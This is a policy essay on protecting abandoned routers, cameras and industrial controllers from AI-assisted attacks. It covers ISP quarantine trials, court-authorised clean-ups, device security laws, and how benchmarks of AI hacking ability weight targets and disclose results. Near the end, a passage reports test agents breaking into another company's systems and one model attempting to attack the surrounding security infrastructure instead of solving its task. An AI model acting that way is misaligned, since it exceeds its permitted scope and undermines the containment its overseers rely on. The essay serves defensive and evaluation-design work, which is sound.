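The timetable may also be too slow. Some unsupported devices can stay on federal networks until August 2027, but open models could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability as early as spring 2027. CISA can act faster in an emergency. When attackers were exploiting Cisco firewalls in 2025, CISA told agencies in *ED 25-03* to disconnect unsupported firewalls, check for break-ins and upgrade the rest.

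### What internet providers can do

Households can't be expected to keep an inventory of their devices, but internet providers can help. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that about 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to broadband providers. A provider can match an address to a customer, which outside researchers normally can't do.

Filtering is probably the cheapest measure. The provider blocks incoming connections to services that households rarely mean to expose to the internet, such as a router's remote-management page. This can protect a device of any age without its owner doing anything, though it inconveniences the few customers who use those services. It would not have stopped XCPE, whose malware was already in the TV boxes when people bought them.

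Providers can also quarantine infected customers. Çetin and colleagues studied this at a European provider with several million customers. The provider blocked quarantined customers' internet access except to 41 sites, including online banking and sources of security software. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, but they lost this option after repeated infections.

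The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with a Mirai infection to three groups.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by about 18 percentage points compared with the group that received no notice, though the groups were small and the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. The 92% overstates quarantine's effect because about three-quarters of the infections would have gone away anyway.

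One likely reason is that restarting a device removes Mirai, and people switch their devices off for many reasons. The flaw or weak password remains after a restart. When the researchers restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six caught Mirai again. The average time to reinfection ranged from under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage device.

Real customers did much better. Of 97 customers the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. Around 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email, so some vulnerable devices may have stayed unplugged. But among customers who weren't notified, most infections that cleared up also stayed away for at least three more weeks.

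These results may not hold for newer malware. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, but some later malware doesn't. The study also followed infections from 2017 and 2018, before AI could help attackers find new ways back in.

Customers often misunderstood the instructions. About a third of those in quarantine ran an antivirus program on their computer, which doesn't remove malware from a camera. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Turcios Rodriguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial with 177 customers. Of those told about the infection, 92% took at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24% took all five. Following the instructions raised the chance of a successful clean-up by 32%, while competing malware lowered it by 54%. In *Am I Infected?* (2025), Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues watched 17 customers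 try to clean up a device, and only four completed every step.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half the quarantined customers in the study by Çetin and colleagues called the help desk. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 complained that they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for these calls, but much of the benefit goes to strangers the botnet would have attacked. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) describes the same incentive problem. It cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers, although they claimed to notify all those they knew about.

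Governments can organise this work, as Japan does through its NOTICE project. Providers receive lists of addresses that appear to have infected or vulnerable devices, then identify the customers and contact them. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) reports what providers find difficult about this. The European trial suggests that NOTICE will achieve little if it relies on email. Providers can also use quarantine before a device is infected. Çetin (2019) studied this for 1,688 customers whose equipment had open services that attackers could use in flooding attacks, but wasn't necessarily infected.

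Providers have the most control over the routers they supply. Noroozian notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* that many exploited devices are the providers' own routers. A provider can test a fix and push it to every unit, or replace a whole model. The roughly 1.56 million Belgian gateways with the Broadcom flaw belong to three providers. At an invented price of $60 each, replacing them all would cost about $94 million, so a working patch would be far cheaper if Broadcom and the router makers supplied one.

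### Court-authorised clean-ups

Police can sometimes clean infected devices directly. Since a 2016 rule change in the United States, one federal judge can issue a search warrant for remote access to hacked computers in many districts. The FBI used such a warrant against Volt Typhoon's KV Botnet in an operation announced in January 2024, removing the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocking their connection to the botnet.

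The FBI had tested its commands on the same types of router beforehand, but the commands didn't repair the underlying flaws, and restarting a router removed the block. The router could then be hijacked again unless its owner replaced it or secured it in some other way. The operation therefore gave defenders time, which helps more against attackers preparing to disrupt a power grid than against criminals who can come back next month.

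National borders also limit clean-ups. An American judge can't authorise changes to a router in Brazil, and most botnets have devices in dozens of countries. Seizing the servers that control a botnet can help in every country at once, but the devices remain vulnerable to the next botnet.

### What the law requires of makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to support most products with digital parts, including routers, cameras and industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to fix flaws free of charge for at least five years, or for a shorter period if people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

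The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans factory passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess, and it requires makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws. Makers must also say how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum, so they can comply by promising a short period.

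Neither law requires a maker to fix the old devices already in people's homes. The European duty to report exploited flaws does apply to older products, so owners and governments may learn more about attacks on them. But the duty to provide fixes generally covers only products put on the market from 11 December 2027, plus older ones substantially modified after that date.

The European law will take years to affect most of the devices in use. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining older devices each year, half of them will still be in use in mid-2034. The law also can't make a bankrupt company write patches, and five years of support is too short for some newer devices, since many routers stay in service for six to ten years.

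Requiring companies to release the source code and the keys needed to install other firmware would help more in such cases. OpenWrt's volunteers already update many routers after the makers stop, but neither law requires companies to release the code and keys that volunteers would need. Most owners would still be unlikely to install the new firmware themselves.

### Whom early access to AI helps

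AI companies can give defenders a strong model before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and Cisco has used Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for flaws in its products. Early access works best when a company owns the code, can release a fix and has customers who will install it.

The owner of an abandoned camera gets almost none of that benefit. Anthropic reported the 5,087 flaws on its November dashboard to 680 projects, each of which had somebody who could in principle receive a report. If the camera's maker has closed, nobody can act on a report, and if it has only ended support, it can reply that the product is too old. The owner may even be worse off, because a fix in supported software can reveal a flaw that the camera shares.

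Early access could still help these owners indirectly. A firewall maker could learn to block attacks on an old device, and an internet provider could find out which of its gateways to replace first. OpenWrt could fix its own firmware. When a flaw will never be patched, AI companies could therefore report it to internet providers and national security agencies as well as to the device's maker. These reports would be dangerous if they leaked, because the flaws in them would stay open permanently.

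Cisco wants to stop giving every minor flaw a separate CVE number and include small fixes in regular updates instead, partly to avoid giving attackers "detailed roadmaps". Customers who install each update lose little, but owners of retired models can't install them and may have fewer ways to learn that their equipment has the same flaws.

Even organisations that can use AI have trouble keeping up. Martin reported a September warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A hospital, for example, has to know that a fix won't switch off its equipment.

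### Repairing devices without asking the owner

If makers won't fix abandoned devices and owners don't replace them, somebody else could enter the devices remotely and close the flaws. In 2017 academics proposed a program called AntibIoTic that would spread from device to device as Mirai does, but remove malware and improve security. AI makes this idea more practical, because if it reduces the work of studying a rare model enough for attackers to bother, it should also reduce the work of writing a repair.

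People have already tried cruder versions of this without permission. Hajime, a program discovered in 2016, spread to connected devices and closed some of the routes that Mirai used, but the protection disappeared when the device restarted. BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, permanently disabled badly secured devices so that botnets couldn't use them. Its creator claimed it had hit millions of devices.

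Both would normally be illegal. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access or changes, and neither law has a general defence for good intentions. The FBI's clean-ups relied on a warrant rule for computers that someone has already hacked. That rule doesn't clearly allow the government to enter a million routers that are merely vulnerable, and it gives no authority over devices abroad.

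The safety problem may be harder to solve than the legal one. Models with the same name can have different hardware, and most of the firmware that Tay and colleagues collected wouldn't run in their emulator. If a repair worked on 99% of a million devices and broke the rest, it would leave 10,000 households or businesses with dead equipment, though a botnet might never have harmed them. Some of them may have been using that equipment for alarms or remote medical care.

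A repair program would also need a way into every device it was meant to protect. If criminals stole that access, they could use it to build a botnet. Owners would have no easy way to tell an official repair from an attack, and a government could mistake another government's repairs for espionage.

A narrower version is easier to defend. During a serious attack, a court could allow the police to make a small, reversible change to one model of device, if they test it on that model first and tell the owners. The FBI did something close to this with the KV Botnet. For devices that are simply neglected, internet providers could ask customers in advance for permission to secure them, which would avoid most of the legal problem and some of the distrust.

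### An order of priorities

The table compares five measures over five years. Its costs, probabilities and harms are all invented, though the starting risks and the harm to owners match the earlier example of old devices, neglected firms and hardened networks. The harm each measure prevents is the fall in the yearly chance of a break-in, times the harm per break-in, times five. The last column adds $500 of harm to other people for each hijacked home device, and the other rows stay the same.

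| Measure | Cost | Yearly chance of a break-in | Harm to owner | Prevented per $1, owner only | Prevented per $1, with harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter traffic to an old home device | $2 | 15% to 10% | $50 | $6.25 | $68.75 |
| Secure logins and exposed pages at a neglected firm | $5,000 | 6% to 3% | $100,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Then replace the firm's old edge device | $4,000 | 3% to 2% | $100,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
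| Improve monitoring of a hardened network | $50,000 | 1.1% to 0.6% | $2 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Replace an old home router | $80 | 15% to 1% | $50 | $0.44 | $4.81 |

If we count only the owners' losses, replacing home routers ranks last and costs more than it saves. If each hijacked router also does $500 of harm to others, replacement moves up to second place. It starts to pay for itself at about $64 of harm to others per router, and it overtakes securing a neglected firm's logins at about $293. Flooding attacks account for only roughly $21 per router, too little for replacement to pay for itself, but fraud and spying could make the true harm much higher.

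Replacing one household's router may prevent almost none of the harm to strangers, because a botnet like JDY can easily hijack another router. A provider that protects hundreds of thousands of homes at once has a better chance of making hijacked devices scarce. This favours filtering and replacing provider-owned routers over paying households to buy new ones.

With limited money, a reasonable order would be:

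1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be online and secure the logins of those that do, starting with organisations that run essential services.
2. Replace or isolate unsupported edge devices and industrial controllers in those organisations, and patch supported edge devices within hours.
3. Have internet providers filter risky traffic, fix or replace their own vulnerable gateways, and quarantine customers whose devices are already attacking others.
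4. Improve monitoring of hardened networks, moving this up for software suppliers and others whose customers would suffer from a break-in.
5. Replace the remaining home routers and cameras as they wear out, with public subsidies only where a group of devices does unusual harm.

The filter comes third, despite its high return in the table, because that figure is the least certain one there and nobody knows how many attacks on old devices the filter would stop. But it is so cheap that providers needn't wait for organisations to finish the first two steps.

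Counting harm to third parties puts the providers' work first, especially if hijacked home devices help attackers reach hospitals or power companies. It also changes the order within organisations. A small waterworks might lose only a few thousand dollars if someone took over an old controller, so considering only its own losses, it could sensibly put off replacing it. The people who depend on it for drinking water could lose far more, so a government that can fund only a few replacements should consider funding that one first.

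## How tests of AI hacking ability should weight their targets

People who test how well AI systems can hack have to decide which targets matter most, though they rarely say so. A test that consists only of browser flaws gives old routers a weight of zero. Most current tests give such devices little or no weight, partly because open-source programs are much easier to test than cameras or industrial controllers.

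### What current tests contain

Many early tests used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable server to find hidden text. Cybench, a well-known set, has 40 puzzles from human competitions. Such puzzles are easy to mark, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) points out that they mostly test skills on Linux servers. Real attackers also encounter Windows computers and the specialised operating systems of industrial equipment. Ghanem thinks few realistic test networks exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real ones.

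*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source programs. The AI system gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, the input must crash the old version of the program but not the fixed one. The test therefore can't include unfixed flaws.

Other tests cover a narrower range of software. The 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI and AISI used come from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, and all are in the browser's V8 engine. CVE-Bench has 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a test in which agents look for unknown flaws in the current versions of seven widely used programs, including Firefox and the web server nginx.

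AISI's cyber ranges simulate company networks. They go from The Last Ones, which is weakly defended, to Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only one of them, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial equipment.

Few tests use firmware. Zhang and colleagues ran FirmHive on 49 real firmware images, while Swinea and colleagues attacked practice systems full of deliberate flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* includes physical phones and routers as well as databases and other software, and Irregular plans to add a broader range of embedded systems.

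| Test | Targets | Embedded | Closed-source | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles | Few or none | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | None | None | None |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | None | None | None |
| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws | None | None | Not reported |
| CatastropheBench | 7 programs | None | None | None |
| Zero Energy | 1 simulated company network | Few if any | Some, including Windows | None reported |
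| Cooling Tower | 1 simulated industrial system | Some, simulated | Not reported | Not reported |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges | Some routers | Some | None reported |
| FirmHive's test set | 49 firmware images | All | At least partly | Not reported |

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges but hasn't published how many involved routers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share.

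### What the safety frameworks count as dangerous

AI companies use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which could include flaws in an old router. However, OpenAI later explained High as the ability to develop zero-day exploits that work remotely "against well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Both routes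 to Critical require success against hardened systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. The evidence it described was a perfect score on ExploitBench, tests on 20 newer flaws in the same browser engine, and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. None of these involved a router, camera or industrial controller.

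The thresholds may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company used the existing definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

Other companies' policies differ. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Such organisations are much closer to the neglected firms attacked in 2026. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and provides for risk reports and outside review.

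A threshold based on hardened targets could miss an AI model that is dangerous to older devices. Suppose the AI can't break into a modern browser but can write working exploits for 500 old router models at a cost of $50 per exploit. It wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, and whether it counted as High would depend on how OpenAI interpreted "operationally relevant".

OpenAI could reasonably reply that its framework is about catastrophes. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and even the largest botnets have done far less than that. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and criminals were already hijacking cameras in bulk in 2016. But OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different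 kind of attacker, so harm from cheap attacks on rare devices could still count as net new.

The gap probably matters least for the strongest models. If a model reaches Critical for its ability to attack browsers, the resulting safeguards should also make it harder to use against routers. Weaker open models are a bigger concern because they may never reach that threshold and anyone can remove their safeguards. Kimi K3, for example, failed on the Chrome flaws but could sometimes take over a weakly defended network.

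### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models have the following invented success rates. The last two rows combine each model's results using different weights for hardened targets, neglected organisations and old devices, in that order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardened targets | 10% | 30% |
| Neglected organisations | 70% | 60% |
| Old devices | 50% | 20% |
| Overall, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 32% | 38% |
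| Overall, with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 52% | 33% |

Model B is more dangerous by the first set of weights and Model A by the second. If neglected organisations keep a weight of 0.3, the two models tie when hardened targets have a weight of 0.48, and Model B is more dangerous above that.

Testers can set weights without meaning to. Suppose a test has 60 hardened targets, 30 neglected ones and 10 old devices. If the testers report the percentage of all targets a model broke into, they give the hardened targets as a group six times the weight of the old devices.

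CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, for example, gave all the weight to a single browser engine. CAISI normally combines results from several benchmarks, but for Kimi K3 it used only ExploitBench. It disclosed this and gave the estimate a wider margin of error, but a margin calculated only from browser flaws can't show how well the model would do against a camera.

### The case for hardened targets

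Easy tests stop being useful once every good model passes them. In 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of CyberGym's tasks. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.5% and TrendAI's own system, which combines several models with conventional tools, solved 97%. Scores on ExploitBench rose even faster. In July, the most capable models fully exploited only about half of its flaws, and by September Astra had a perfect score.

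A test of cameras with factory passwords would be useless for comparing such models, since they would probably all succeed. New abilities are more likely to show up on targets that earlier models couldn't break into. Astra, for instance, built a complete attack on a hardened browser from previously unknown flaws.

Results on supported software also help defenders. If a model breaks into a browser in a laboratory, the maker can fix the flaw before open models can do the same. *CyberGym* found 35 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches as a by-product, and the developers of those programs could fix them.

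But Irregular notes that a test the best models have mastered is still useful for comparing smaller models, and attackers have mostly used cheap models so far. Some old devices may also be hard to hack. A model that does well against browsers could fail against an industrial controller with an unusual chip and secret software, so testers shouldn't assume that every unsupported product belongs in the easy group.

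### The case for old devices

At least hundreds of thousands of legacy devices are online, and a flaw in one may stay open for as long as the device works. Suppose a browser maker needs 30 days to get a fix to most users, while a retired router stays in use for another six years. An exploit for the router then remains useful about 73 times as long. A test that counts the two exploits equally ignores this difference.

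An AI agent that does well on hardened software may still do poorly on firmware, where it may need physical equipment or encounter unfamiliar processors. Without separate firmware tests, we can't tell how quickly those obstacles are disappearing.

Retired products also make it easier for testers to compare results over time, because firmware that nobody updates stays the same. Irregular warns that results from June and September aren't comparable even on the same set of challenges, because flaws made public in the meantime make the challenges easier. Developers also keep changing current software. With retired products, a tester could test new models on the same firmware image for years. Published flaws could still end up in the models' training data, so some of the devices would have to remain secret.

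The main objection to weighting old devices heavily is that many are already easy to hijack. A model that breaks into 90% of them may add nothing if a list of factory passwords would have worked on the same devices. Old devices belong in the tests, but a model's scores on them mean little without a comparison with ordinary tools.

### What ordinary tools can already do

TrendAI's results show how much this comparison can matter. About 30% of its CyberGym solutions used no AI. Many of these came from fuzzing, a decades-old technique that automatically feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. In some cases, a fuzzer needed 60 seconds for a task that would have taken an AI agent 18 minutes and cost $6.

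If GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5% included every task that TrendAI solved without AI, the model added only about 55 percentage points. This figure is rough because TrendAI's fuzzers started with inputs from a large private collection, chosen because they had worked on related flaws. Agents may have produced some of those inputs in earlier rounds, and an attacker without the collection would solve fewer tasks.

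The same comparison would change the scores of the two invented models. Suppose ordinary tools succeed against 1% of hardened targets, 20% of neglected organisations and 45% of old devices. If Model A succeeds against every target that ordinary tools do, it adds 9, 50 and 5 percentage points respectively. Model B adds 29 points for hardened targets and 40 for neglected organisations, but nothing for old devices if ordinary tools also succeed against every old device it breaks into. With the weights that favour old devices, A's lead shrinks from 19 points to 4.

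Testers need to compare a model with ordinary tools target by target. Out of 100 old devices, ordinary tools might break into 45 and a model into 50. If only 30 devices are in both groups, the model adds 20 devices rather than the 5 found by subtracting one total from the other.

For routers and cameras, a good baseline would be factory passwords plus public exploits. The public exploits that Tay and colleagues tried appeared to work on more than half of their device models, without AI choosing or adapting them. Testers could try these methods first and give an AI system credit only for the additional devices it breaks into. They should use today's ordinary tools rather than those of 2021, because people keep publishing flaws in retired products, which raises the baseline even without AI.

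### Separate scores and the cost of a success

If testers report a separate score for each kind of target, readers can apply their own weights, and nobody has to agree on a single set. Irregular does something similar by reporting FrontierCyber scores by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any challenge at the Elite level, which readers couldn't tell from the totals alone.

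Grouping targets by Irregular's difficulty levels isn't a substitute for grouping them by kind, though. Irregular predicts difficulty partly from how closely people have already examined a system and how strong its defences are, so poorly examined firmware would probably tend to fall into the easier levels, mixed with other software. A reader then couldn't tell how well a model did against routers.

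Each group also has to be large enough. If a model breaks into 5 of 10 randomly chosen devices, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If it breaks into 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%.

A success rate also says little about what an attack costs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying pays on average

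cost per success = c / p

A model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $200 per success on average, so it is cheaper than one that always succeeds but costs $300 per attempt. Cost per success matters most for old devices, since an attacker can try thousands of them and ignore the failures. At a monitored company, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, so a high success rate is worth paying for.

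Testers should report typical costs instead of the most striking ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) highlights the cost of the quickest run on Zero Energy, which was less than a third of the median cost. TrendAI paid about $6,000 for AI services to solve roughly 1,460 tasks, or about $4 each, but that leaves out its engineers' time and the years of research behind its private collection. For embedded devices, the cost should also include buying the hardware and paying the people who connect it.

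Supporting software can affect a score as much as the choice of model. TrendAI's system relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, yet it beat newer models without such a system. It had 60 rounds of development on the same benchmark, so it might do worse on new tasks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which Claude Mythos scored 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46 on attacking a company network. According to the headline, cheap software erased that ranking. Testers should therefore give each model the best supporting software an attacker could plausibly get, and report what they used.

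### Weights based on devices and harm

Some readers, such as a government deciding which models to examine first, will still want a single number. A test could then weight each kind of target by the harm that attacks on it would do if they all succeeded. This example uses the invented target counts and harms from earlier, along with invented attack rates.

| Kind of target | Number | Attacked each year | Harm per break-in | Harm if every attack succeeded |
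|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old devices | 1,000,000 | 30% | $50 | $15 million |
| Neglected firms | 200,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $2 billion |
| Hardened networks | 10,000 | 5% | $2 million | $1 billion |

Multiplying the last column by the two models' original success rates gives about $1.51 billion of harm a year for Model A and $1.50 billion for Model B, practically a tie. If each hijacked device also does $5,000 of harm to other people, the figures become $2.26 billion and $1.80 billion, and A is clearly more dangerous. So whether A looks clearly more dangerous can depend on the harm to other people, which is one of the least certain numbers. Testers who use such weights should publish results for several plausible values of that harm.

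These totals include harm that attackers could do without AI. To estimate the harm AI adds, testers would count only the extra successes with AI over ordinary tools.

Deployment data can also help testers choose devices within a group. The seven D-Link models listed earlier had about 491,000 devices online in 2021. An AI system that could break into only the two most common models would succeed on 29% of the models but 65% of the devices. One that could break into only the four rarest would succeed on 57% of the models but 9% of the devices. Tests can easily report both the share of devices, which better measures how large a botnet could become, and the share of models, which better measures how much protection rarity still gives.

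Test designers could also base the weights on records of real attacks. Going by VulnCheck's 2025 data, a test could take about four in ten of its edge devices from products at or probably past end of life, a far larger share than in any of the benchmarks of current software. But these records show what attackers did with earlier tools. AI may lead attackers to choose other targets, and a test that copied last year's attacks exactly would be slow to detect that change.

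### Publishing results on devices nobody can patch

When testers find a flaw in supported software, they normally tell the maker privately and publish the details after a fix is available. CatastropheBench follows this practice. Its operators must restrict access to any successful exploit and contact the maker first, and Valentine says the public result can wait until the maker has had a chance to fix the flaw. An abandoned router may have no maker to contact or fix to wait for.

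Even a result without technical details can help an attacker. Someone who reads that a model broke into a certain camera in three hours for $40 learns that the camera has a flaw and that finding it is cheap. Anyone with a similar model can then repeat the search.

Owners could benefit from the warning by unplugging the device. Suppose 10,000 cameras are in use and attackers hijack 10% of them a year, or 1,000. If publishing the result raises the rate to 15% and only 2% of owners unplug their cameras, attackers hijack 1,470. A third of owners would have to unplug their cameras to keep publication from increasing the number of hijackings. Well-run companies might disconnect that much of their equipment, but home camera owners are unlikely to.

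Some security researchers publish attacks on discontinued devices to draw attention to the risk. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes how its team broke into two home-network devices for Junkyard, a hacking contest for discontinued products. A contest like this can persuade people that old equipment is dangerous. A benchmark could produce hundreds of such findings with each new model, and the argument for publishing the first few doesn't justify publishing them all.

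Testers could choose products that have almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues looked up retired models on ZoomEye and found no devices online for most of them. Some may still be in use behind home routers or share code with common models, so testers would have to check for shared code before publishing anything about a flaw.

A laboratory could test models on synthetic devices by building firmware for a product that doesn't exist, with the old components and careless programming typical of real ones. It could publish every result without endangering owners of real devices, provided the firmware didn't reuse vulnerable code from products still in use. But the builders might make the flaws too easy to find, and models could learn the answers once they were public. A synthetic router with no planted flaws, like Zero Energy, could avoid part of this problem.

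**Isolated test networks.** Agents must not be able to reach anyone else's equipment during a test. OpenAI reports that agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of these tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals pass through walls, so an agent with a radio could attack a neighbour's router even if its computer had no internet connection. Tests on physical devices therefore belong in a shielded room.

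For real devices still in use, testers can publish totals for each kind of target without naming products. For example, they could report that a model broke into 22 of 60 unsupported routers, that ordinary tools had already broken into 15 of those 22, and that the median cost was $35. Totals like these (the numbers here are invented) would be very informative for policymakers while giving attackers very little help. If all the routers in a group came from one or two brands, though, readers could still infer which brands were vulnerable, so each group should include products from many makers.

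Outsiders can't easily check results in this form, but independent reviewers could examine the full records and confirm the totals. Anthropic's policy similarly provides for redactions in its risk reports and external review of them. The reviewers should work on the testers' isolated systems and keep no copies, because a stolen list of flaws in unpatchable devices would stay useful to attackers for years.
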